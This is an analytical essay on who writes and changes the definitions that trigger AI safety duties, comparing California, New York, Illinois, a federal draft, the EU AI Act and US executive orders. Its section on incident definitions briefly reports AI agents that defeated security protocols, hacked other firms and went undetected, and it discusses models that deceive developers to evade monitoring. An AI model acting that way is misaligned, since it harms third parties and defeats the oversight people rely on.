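# Who controls the definitions that trigger AI safety obligations

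## How a definition switches a safety duty on or off

AI safety obligations are duties on the people who build or use artificial intelligence, such as testing a system before release, reporting accidents, or keeping a person in charge of certain decisions. Governments impose most of them, and companies take on others voluntarily. Hardly any apply to all AI. The drafter writes the duty in one clause, attaches it to a term such as "frontier model" or "high-risk system", and defines that term elsewhere. This trigger definition determines whether the duty applies to a particular model, system, decision or company. Whoever can write, change, interpret or apply the definition holds definitional authority, and can widen or remove the duty without changing its wording.

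Legal definitions need not follow ordinary speech. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, likens legal rules to a simple code, in which a short term stands in for a much longer phrase in a definitions section. Non-lawyers often misread such terms by giving them their everyday meaning. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new phrase usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order gives it the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in the US Code, so it covers exactly what the old one did (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders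 US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If lawmakers adopted such a draft, it could change what the law covers.

### The parts of a trigger definition

Suppose a legislature wants employers to test the software that sifts job applications. It might pass this invented law:

Suppose a law bars employers from using high-risk hiring software unless an independent laboratory has tested it for safety in the past twelve months. The law defines high-risk hiring software as software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants, handles more than 10,000 applications a year, and has a significant effect on who gets the job. Software that meets the first two conditions is treated as meeting the third unless the employer proves otherwise. Software has no significant effect if a person reviews each application before the employer rejects it, and software that only schedules interviews is not high-risk.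 The definition takes effect when the national standards body publishes a method for measuring significant effect.

Section 1 holds the whole duty. The rest settles who owes it.

Item (a) is a list of uses. Lists are easy to apply, but they miss whatever the drafter did not foresee. This list, for example, does not cover software that decides who sees a job advert, even though that software shapes the pool of applicants.

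Item (b) is a numerical threshold. For AI models, it is usually set on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This threshold is easy to enforce because a developer can estimate the number before training starts and an inspector can check it. Its weakness is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Item (c) is a general test. A court can apply it to software that nobody had imagined when the law passed, but until a regulator or judge rules, an employer near the boundary has to guess whether it applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, combined the two approaches. It had a general test for models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, and a compute threshold to use until the Department of Commerce wrote something more detailed.

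Because the items are joined by "and", software must meet all three, and each added item narrows the category. If they were joined by "or", each added item would widen it. California legislators switched from "or" to "and" in 2024 while amending SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models. An early version covered a model that crossed a compute threshold *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that did. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a newly trained model only if it crossed the threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

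Section 3(1) creates a rebuttable presumption that the software affects hiring unless the employer shows that it does not. Without the presumption, the regulator would have to show the effect. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar presumption for general-purpose models above a compute threshold.

Section 3(2) is a deeming clause, a rule that something does or does not fall under a term regardless of the term's ordinary meaning. If a recruiter follows the software's ranking nine times in ten, the software has a large effect on who gets the job in the ordinary sense, but not in law, provided the recruiter reviews each application. Deeming clauses can also bring something under a term. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list is "new", even if chemists have long known about it.

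*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of AI definitions, records that Colorado's 2024 AI act exempted calculators and spell-checkers unless they made "consequential decisions" about people. Without that condition, a firm could have avoided the act by running its hiring decisions through an exempt tool. A federal magistrate judge stayed the act in April 2026 and the state replaced it with a weaker one, according to *Daily Briefing* (2026), a digest of law-firm notes. Exemptions that depend on a stated purpose are easier to abuse. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how Japan used the scientific research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

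### Where definitions sit, and who can change them

The invented law puts almost everything in a statute. Real regimes spread their definitions across several kinds of instrument, and the choice of instrument largely determines who can change a term and how quickly.

| Instrument | Who can change the definition | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Months to years; occasionally weeks |
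| Regulation | An agency or minister with delegated power, meaning authority from the legislature to make binding rules | Several months to several years in the US |
| Official guidance | The agency that applies the law | Weeks to months |
| Technical standard | A standards body's committees | Often years |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | As fast as they agree |
| Company policy | The company alone | Any day it chooses |

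American agencies usually have to publish a proposed change, take public comments, answer them, and then wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. They can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department's export control bureau did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip sales to China. In a more ordinary case, state law told California's privacy agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology but did not define the phrase. The agency opened its rulemaking in November 2024 and finished in September 2025. Legislatures can be faster, as when Colorado's act went from introduction to enactment in just over five weeks.

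A regulation can make a statutory definition more precise but generally cannot override it, and courts decide whether it has done so. In 2010 the US Department of Energy ruled that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of 1 horsepower or more was too powerful to be small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department, as the law then required. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright*, so a court today would ask which reading is more faithful to the statute. Congress can still let an agency define a term if it does so in clear words, but relying on implied permission has become risky. Cavello and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that Congress can no longer hand definitions over to agencies.

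Some of the bodies that shape AI definitions cannot impose them on anyone. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI recommendation is not binding. Drafters copied the OECD's wording along with its ambiguities, including an unclear line between an AI "model" and an AI "system", which carry different duties under the EU's AI Act.

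### Five ways to remove the duty without touching it

A hypothetical supermarket chain receives 40,000 job applications a year. Its software scores every applicant, and recruiters open only the files with the best scores. Under the invented law, the chain must pay for a test every year. Any one of five changes would remove that duty without changing Section 1.

If the legislature raises the number from 10,000 to 50,000, the definition immediately stops covering the chain. If the statute had let a minister set the number, the change would not need a vote.

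One way to switch off a safety duty is to add an exemption. A new line in section 3 excludes software that performs "only a preparatory task". In the chain, the justification is that scoring only prepares for a recruiter's decision. Nobody has claimed that the software is safe or that it has changed.

The labour ministry redefines human review. Under its new guidance, a manager "reviews" an application by seeing the name and score on a list and approving the whole list with one click. Section 3(2) now exempts the chain from the law. Yew and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a human veneer, and warn that it may do little to reduce harm because people tend to over-rely on AI advice. California's privacy rules are stricter. They require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A definition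 can also raise the degree of influence AI must have on a decision before the law applies. Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed rules that would cover AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Software that only shortlists applicants would have a good argument that those rules don't cover it.

*Letting the firm classify itself.* If section 3(1) said "determines" instead of "proves", the chain could determine that its software has no significant effect, file the memo and carry on. Real drafts use similar wording. In the final SB 1047, the training cost that decided whether a model was covered was the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Firms have a financial incentive to classify themselves out of the duty, since Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing a system into line with the EU's AI Act can cost as much as €400,000. Self-assessment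 can still be a sensible way to spare a regulator thousands of trivial files, provided someone checks a sample of the answers.

Delaying a standard can suspend a safety duty. Under the invented section 4, nothing is high-risk until the standards body publishes its method. If the committee misses its deadline by three years, the duty doesn't apply for those three years, and no official has to defend a decision to suspend it. Something similar has happened in Europe. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, cites the "delayed preparation of standards". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the date for the uses on the Act's list, which include employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators voted for that delay, so the public knows whom to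 blame, whereas a delay under section 4 would happen without a vote.

### Honest updates and strategic redefinition

None of these five edits is improper in itself. Ten thousand applications may turn out to be a poor threshold, and a standard may be late because the measurement is hard. An honest update changes a definition so that the duty still covers the risk it was meant for. Strategic redefinition means changing or interpreting a trigger definition to escape or lighten a duty when the facts about risk have not changed.

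An honest update to a definition and a change made to serve industry can produce the same text. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by the number of theoretical operations a machine could perform each second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. The administration's aim was to avoid harming the American computer industry, which gained from every increase, but the changes also look like honest updating because a limit meant for rare machines had begun to catch common ones. A lobbyist with no interest in security would have asked for the same number and given the same reason. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

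Firms also tend to know first when a definition is out of date, because they build the technology and pay for compliance. Their complaint may be both self-interested and correct, so who is asking for a change proves little. Which systems the change would exclude is better evidence. If the supermarket chain's software treats the same applicants the same way before and after the edit, the case for an update has to rest on something new, such as test results showing that the software does less harm than legislators feared. It also helps to know whether a change would narrow or widen the law. The performance test in the early SB 1047 would have kept capable models covered even when developers learned to train them with less compute, and developers had little reason to ask for that.

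Banning changes to definitions would be a poor remedy, because a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of risk over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends mechanisms for revising both the numbers and the things they measure. It also recommends that policymakers state their intended outcome clearly. Without that statement, there is no standard for judging later changes.

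### Four contested terms and four candidates

Most of the argument over who controls these definitions concerns four terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each regime draws the boundary differently. In the EU's AI Act, a *high-risk system* is AI in one of the listed products or uses that carry the heaviest duties short of a ban; the phrase also appeared in Colorado's act. *Significant effect* comes from data protection law, which uses it to decide whether an automated decision affects a person enough to trigger legal protections. *Meaningful human control* is a proposed standard for how much control people must have over weapon systems' use of force, and governments disagree about whether to define it at all.

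The closing chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues points out that discrimination, unsafe products and deception all predate AI, and that a law aimed directly at such harms need not define AI. A ban on discriminatory hiring binds the supermarket chain whether software or a manager screens the applicants. Duties to test a model before it harms anyone are harder to write this way, because the law has to identify the model in advance.

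Where a definition is unavoidable, four main groups could control it. Legislatures have the strongest democratic claim but usually the slowest procedures. Executives, meaning ministers, agencies and the European Commission, can move faster and hire specialists, but a new government can use the same power to loosen the definition. Standards bodies have engineers who can specify what a test should measure, but companies supply many of those engineers. AI companies see what their models can do before anyone else, but they also pay for every duty the definition triggers.

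## Writing the definition of "frontier model" into statute

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for developers of the most capable AI models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and two members of Congress have circulated a federal draft. All four texts start by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order. They then add conditions about cost or revenue, which play a large part in determining which developers have obligations.

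### The case for legislatures

The definition of a frontier model determines which companies must publish safety plans and report accidents, and so which dangers the public hears about. People who want legislatures to write the definition think voters should be able to remove whoever makes that choice.

Statutes are also harder to overturn. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that the great effort of passing a statute gives it a legitimacy and legal resilience that regulations lack. A company can challenge an agency's definition in court by arguing that the agency exceeded its powers, and this argument has had better odds in federal court since *Loper Bright*. A company can't use it against a definition that the legislature enacted, although it can still argue that the statute is unconstitutional.

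Companies gain certainty as well. A developer may commit tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run before it has a model to test, and it wants to know then which duties will apply. A number in a statute changes only by a majority vote, whereas an agency with the power to reset it could do so between the start of the run and the release.

Legislatures also leave a public record of their changes. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, its law on frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, lists thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed it, including raising the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Outsiders may never see such a list when an agency changes its reading of a phrase or a company edits its own policy.

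### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

California's first attempt, SB 1047, included a performance test in the version that the state Senate passed in May 2024. Under that test, the bill also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, if they used enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match a 10^26-operation model from 2024 on common benchmarks.

Suppose that better algorithms let a developer match such a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The new model uses only a fifth of the compute threshold, but the bill would still have covered it because it passes the performance test. The test's comparison was fixed at 2024, so it would have covered more models each year as the field advanced, eventually including those from small companies and university groups.

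Whether that was a flaw depends on the purpose of the law. If models with 2024-level abilities are dangerous, the law should still apply when small companies can afford to train one. If the law exists to monitor the newest models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise with the frontier. SB 1047's supporters never had to settle this. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost floor, calculated at average cloud prices.

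The new condition excluded nothing at first, because training with 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Under the final text, the real threshold was the larger of 10^26 operations and the number that $100 million would buy. These are equal when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If a dollar bought twice that, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, although the number in the bill would still be 10^26. The law would therefore have loosened as compute got cheaper, without a vote, an announcement, or any change to its wording.

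SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to update the definition by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a Board of Frontier Models. In the June 2024 version, the board had five seats, including one for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures and the duty based on them stayed in force until it acted.

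The agency could change only the compute figures, however. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) reassured worried companies that the cost floor "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". The committee did not discuss how this could also keep the agency from tightening the definition. If $100 million came to buy 2 × 10^26 operations, cutting the compute threshold to 10^25 would have covered no new models, because every model between the two figures would still have cost less than the floor. The agency could then only have loosened the definition, though Governor Newsom vetoed the bill before it had the chance to change the threshold.

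### SB 53: two tiers and a power struck out

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines four terms, each building on the one before. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

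The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages. The law also counts affiliates, so a rich parent company cannot avoid obligations by putting its models in a subsidiary with no income. Coverage depends on how much compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, which should exempt a small firm that makes minor changes to someone else's large model. The definition still leaves gaps, since a model trained only on protein sequences would probably fail the "broad data" test however much compute went into it, whereas Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models.

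All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is at immediate risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The law lets each company set the standards in its own framework.

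In July 2025, SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September legislators had removed that power. The bill instead required the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which kept the authority to make them. About a year earlier, SB 1047 would have let an agency rewrite the compute figures itself.

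They also used it to narrow the law. The committee's September analysis attributes the changes to "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. When the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, a developer with revenue of $300 million and a model above 10^26 operations dropped from the upper tier to the lower and no longer had to publish a risk framework, although its model had not changed. The natural defence is that a smaller firm bears the cost of compliance less easily. Elected politicians can fairly weigh that, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the model is.

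The public record was complete but came late. The amended bill is dated 5 September, and the committee heard it on 11 September. The committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. A group that wanted to fight the new revenue threshold had less than a week to read the text, work out who was no longer covered and find a legislator willing to take up the issue.

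### New York, Illinois and the draft in Congress

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition, which Gluck compares with California's in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. RAISE covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by *distillation* from a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of the stronger model's ability with far less compute.

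The distillation clause had a narrow effect because RAISE put its duties only on "large developers", meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $12 million distilling a rival's best model would have made a "frontier model" under the law but had no duties. The clause mattered mostly for companies that were already above the $100 million threshold and sold small versions of their own large models.

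In March 2026 legislators amended the act, removing both the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. It now covers cheap models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no longer covers small models that inherit a large model's abilities. The amended act closely follows California's pattern of one compute threshold with a higher tier for revenue above $500 million.

Illinois followed the same pattern in SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits for the largest developers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, credits SB 53 with inspiring both laws and describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.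 Because the definitions match, companies don't have to classify their models three different ways, but if 10^26 turns out to be the wrong threshold, three legislatures will have to correct it separately.

The federal text is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in mid-2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws, it keeps the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million tier but counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* specifies that laws on the use or deployment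 of AI would survive.

The sponsors published it as a discussion draft, which invites comment before any formal bill, and Congress has not enacted it. In November 2026 Newsom was still attacking the federal government for failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI.

### Three developers, seven texts

Three invented companies show what these differences amount to. Assume that compute costs 60 cents per 10^18 operations.

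The *large company* trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for $300 million and has revenue of $4 billion. The *start-up* trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $72 million and has revenue of $20 million. The *distiller* trains a small model on the outputs of the large company's model, using 2 × 10^25 operations, for $12 million. The small model matches the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024. The distiller has revenue of $900 million because it sells many other products.

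| Text | Large company | Start-up | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| SB 1047, final | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Upper tier | Lower tier | Not covered |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE, amended 2026 | Upper tier | Lower tier | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Upper tier | Lower tier | Not covered |
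| Great American AI Act draft | Upper tier | Not covered | Not covered |

Every text catches the large company, so the argument over definitions is really about the other two.

The start-up's status depends on which financial condition each law uses. Its training run passed 10^26 operations but cost too little to be covered by the final SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it have no financial test for the lower tier, so they cover the start-up but impose few duties on it. In California it must publish the short report, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and be honest about catastrophic risk. The federal draft would not impose even these duties, because $20 million is below its financial threshold. If the draft's suspension of state laws covered SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it, as the Future of Privacy Forum thinks likely, the start-up could go from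 being covered in three states to having no frontier duties anywhere. The scope of the suspension is unclear, because requiring a report at release might count as regulating deployment, which the draft leaves to the states.

The distiller falls outside six of the seven texts. Its $900 million in revenue does not matter, because revenue is considered only for companies that have already passed the compute test. Only the May 2024 performance test covers it. That test depended on whether the training compute was large enough to lead one to expect such performance, so the distiller could argue that its model's ability came from the large company's outputs.

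California's legislators knew they were leaving this out. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a finding from the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". I think including this finding was good drafting because it gives later legislators a stated reason to widen the definition, but it does nothing about distilled models in the meantime.

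### What counts as an incident

A frontier developer has to report an event only if it meets another trigger definition, that of a "critical safety incident". SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. The amendments to SB 53 narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm, so loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

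Within a year, real incidents tested that narrower definition. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, cites AI agents that defeated their companies' security protocols and hacked other firms, sometimes undetected for months. An agent that breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody falls outside the loss-of-control category. Whether it falls under the deception category depends on how it got out and on who decides what "materially" means. Newsom asked officials for proposals to bring a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recently reported ones, into the definition.

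The federal draft, by contrast, does not require actual harm, so the server break-in should be reportable. But it leaves out the deception category, so a model that tricked its monitors but did nothing else might never appear in a report. For anyone worried about losing control of AI systems, that deception is arguably the more useful warning. A combined definition would cover both events.

### Can a statute keep up?

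The usual objection to putting numbers in statutes is that they are slow to amend, and that is a real concern here. A threshold can cover too many companies or too few. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, warns of "scope creep" as more companies train above 10^26 operations. The distiller raises the concerns the law addresses but is too small to be covered.

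Defenders of statutes answer with a hybrid, in which the definition stays in the statute and an expert body reviews it every year. Orrick describes SB 53, which takes this approach, as designed to evolve. But the California Department of Technology can only make recommendations, and it appears to have published none so far. It took comments until 1 June 2026. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed a first deadline of 1 January 2027 and showed nothing filed as of August 2026.

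The department's forthcoming report will cover only three terms: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department's review leaves out "critical safety incident", the definition that events had tested most, so that definition had to go through the governor's separate order.

The law also directs the department to look for a definition that is simple, that lets developers tell before training whether it covers them, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and revenue thresholds meet these criteria fairly well, but a test of what a model can do meets them poorly because nobody can run it before the model exists. The department could still recommend a lower compute threshold, but its instructions tend to discourage the kind of test that would cover the distiller.

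Its stated aim also favours raising the threshold as the field advances, because the department must keep the term "frontier model" fixed on models at the frontier of development. This resolves the question left open by SB 1047's performance test in favour of watching the newest models. The law would stop covering older abilities that have become cheap to develop, even if they are as dangerous as ever.

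The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted the $50 million floor, the department would have to consider recommending it for California, so the federal change could enter state law even after the three-year suspension ended.

The yearly review doesn't guarantee that the definition will change, and any change would take time. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and the first recommendations are due fifteen months later. If legislators took them up and passed a bill on the same timetable as SB 53, signed in autumn and in force the following January, a new definition would take effect in January 2028. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers point out that in the law's first year alone, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised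 access to outside databases.

The federal draft would give officials slightly more power. From 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would recommend changes to the key definitions each year. The Commerce Secretary could also make binding rules on implementation, including on when a change to a model is "substantial" enough to require a new report. This would give the Secretary some authority over definitions, though on a smaller matter than who is covered.

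I think SB 1047 had a better hybrid design than SB 53, despite its flaw. Its legislators chose the kind of test, left the compute figure to an agency that could make binding regulations, and kept the old figure in force if the agency was late. The design would have worked if they had also let the agency adjust the cost floor, or had left the floor out. SB 53 avoids a frozen cost floor, but it leaves legislators to act on new evidence, even though the review was meant to make up for their slowness.

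Legislatures can act quickly when alarmed. Newsom signed his order on 18 September 2026, and by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the resulting report, as Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. Newsom hoped for a special session, which would let a law take effect at once, but that decision will probably fall to the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra. Getting from an order to draft bills in 74 days took a run of alarming incidents and a governor who made the subject a priority. Distillation and falling compute prices attract much less attention as they make a definition obsolete, and a legislature may not notice until the definition is well out of date.

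The new proposals might make the frontier threshold less important. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's recommendations, including that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, that would cover the distiller and the start-up even if they were not classed as frontier developers. Their obligations would then depend largely on whoever wrote the standards. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing to carry out the new laws before they had passed.

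## Letting the executive set and update the threshold

California's legislature kept the power to redefine "frontier model" for itself. The US federal government and the European Union have given such power to officials. Their arrangements differ in what outsiders can see, how a company can object and how easily the next government can reverse the officials' decisions.

### The case for agencies

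An agency can hire specialists, while a legislator's office has to deal with every subject that comes up for a vote. Agencies also need fewer people's consent to change a rule, so they can write more detailed definitions and revise them more often. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* makes both points and cites the outdated supercomputer controls of the 1990s as a warning. But the executive already controlled the threshold in those controls, so the example also weakens the case for agencies.

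The need to keep some evidence secret is a better argument for executive control. Suppose government hackers find that a new model can break into the control software of a common type of power station. A legislature that lowered its threshold in response would have to explain why, which would alert attackers to the weakness. A security agency can test the model, compare its abilities with what foreign hackers can already do, and set the threshold without publishing its reasons. This argument works for cyberattacks and weapons but is weak for hiring software, where nothing about the danger is secret.

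An agency needs staff to set and update the threshold. In June 2026 the Trump administration put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in joint charge of a new testing process for AI models. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), CISA had by then lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The center, a legal institute critical of the administration, also doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead.

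### Executive Order 14110: a danger test and a stopgap number

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to, had to report their training plans to the government. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

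The order defined these models partly by the danger they posed. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023), such a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. The definition covered a model with such abilities even if the developer added safeguards to keep users from reaching them.

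A model had to meet all of these conditions, so one with only a few billion parameters was exempt however good it was at breaking into computers.

Nobody could apply the danger test with much certainty, so Biden told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the reporting duty and update them regularly. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters whose machines met a networking standard and whose theoretical peak was at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its peak, would complete 10^26 operations, the general threshold for models, in about eleven and a half days.

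While the interim threshold was in force, the danger test did not affect who had to report. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could teach a novice to make a nerve agent would have met the broad definition, but its developer would not have had to report it. When Biden signed the order, 5 × 10^25 was about the most that anyone had used, so the threshold covered no existing model. It was meant to cover the next generation, and reports on those models would have helped the department choose a better threshold.

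The department never finalized its rule. It published a proposal in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, that kept 10^26 as the threshold for models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal duty. The Defense Production Act remained law, but nobody was now directing the department to use it for AI. Revoking the order took only the president's signature, with no vote or comment period, and a later president could restore the duty the same way. The state laws still use the 10^26 threshold.

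### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar job, within limits that legislators set. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent.

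To make that test usable, Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's Executive Order 14110, which covered a general-purpose model if, and only if, it exceeded 10^26 operations. In Europe, a model above 10^25 enters the category unless the provider rebuts the presumption, and a model below the threshold can still qualify.

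Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. With the notice, it may submit arguments, supported by evidence, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

The distiller from the previous section, which trained a small model on a larger one's outputs, used 2 × 10^25 operations, so six of the seven American texts would not cover it. If it sold the model in Europe, it would exceed the Act's threshold and have to notify the Commission. It could then argue that its model only matches the best models of 2024 and that the most advanced models are now far ahead. That argument has some force, because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the current frontier. The Commission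 could reply that the model's reach or particular abilities still create a systemic risk. Whatever the outcome, a regulator would have examined the distiller, which almost none of the American laws would ensure.

The Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The panel can force the question onto the Commission's desk but cannot designate a model itself. In either case the Commission has to apply the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

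- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model can act;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access;
- the number of registered end users.

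Counting users makes the European category broader in kind than either American one. A model of ordinary ability could come closer to designation because much of the economy depends on it. A provider that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with reasons that have arisen since the decision.

Article 51 delegates to the Commission the power to change the 10^25 threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such a change within three months, or six if they extend the period.

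The Commission has also shaped the category by interpretation, which takes less effort. The Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model", on which the whole category rests, contains no number. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that treat training compute of 10^23 operations, together with an ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as indicating such a model. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and neither figure was subject to Parliament's veto, but a company deciding whether to hire compliance staff will plan around both.

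### Executive Order 14409: a classified threshold

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

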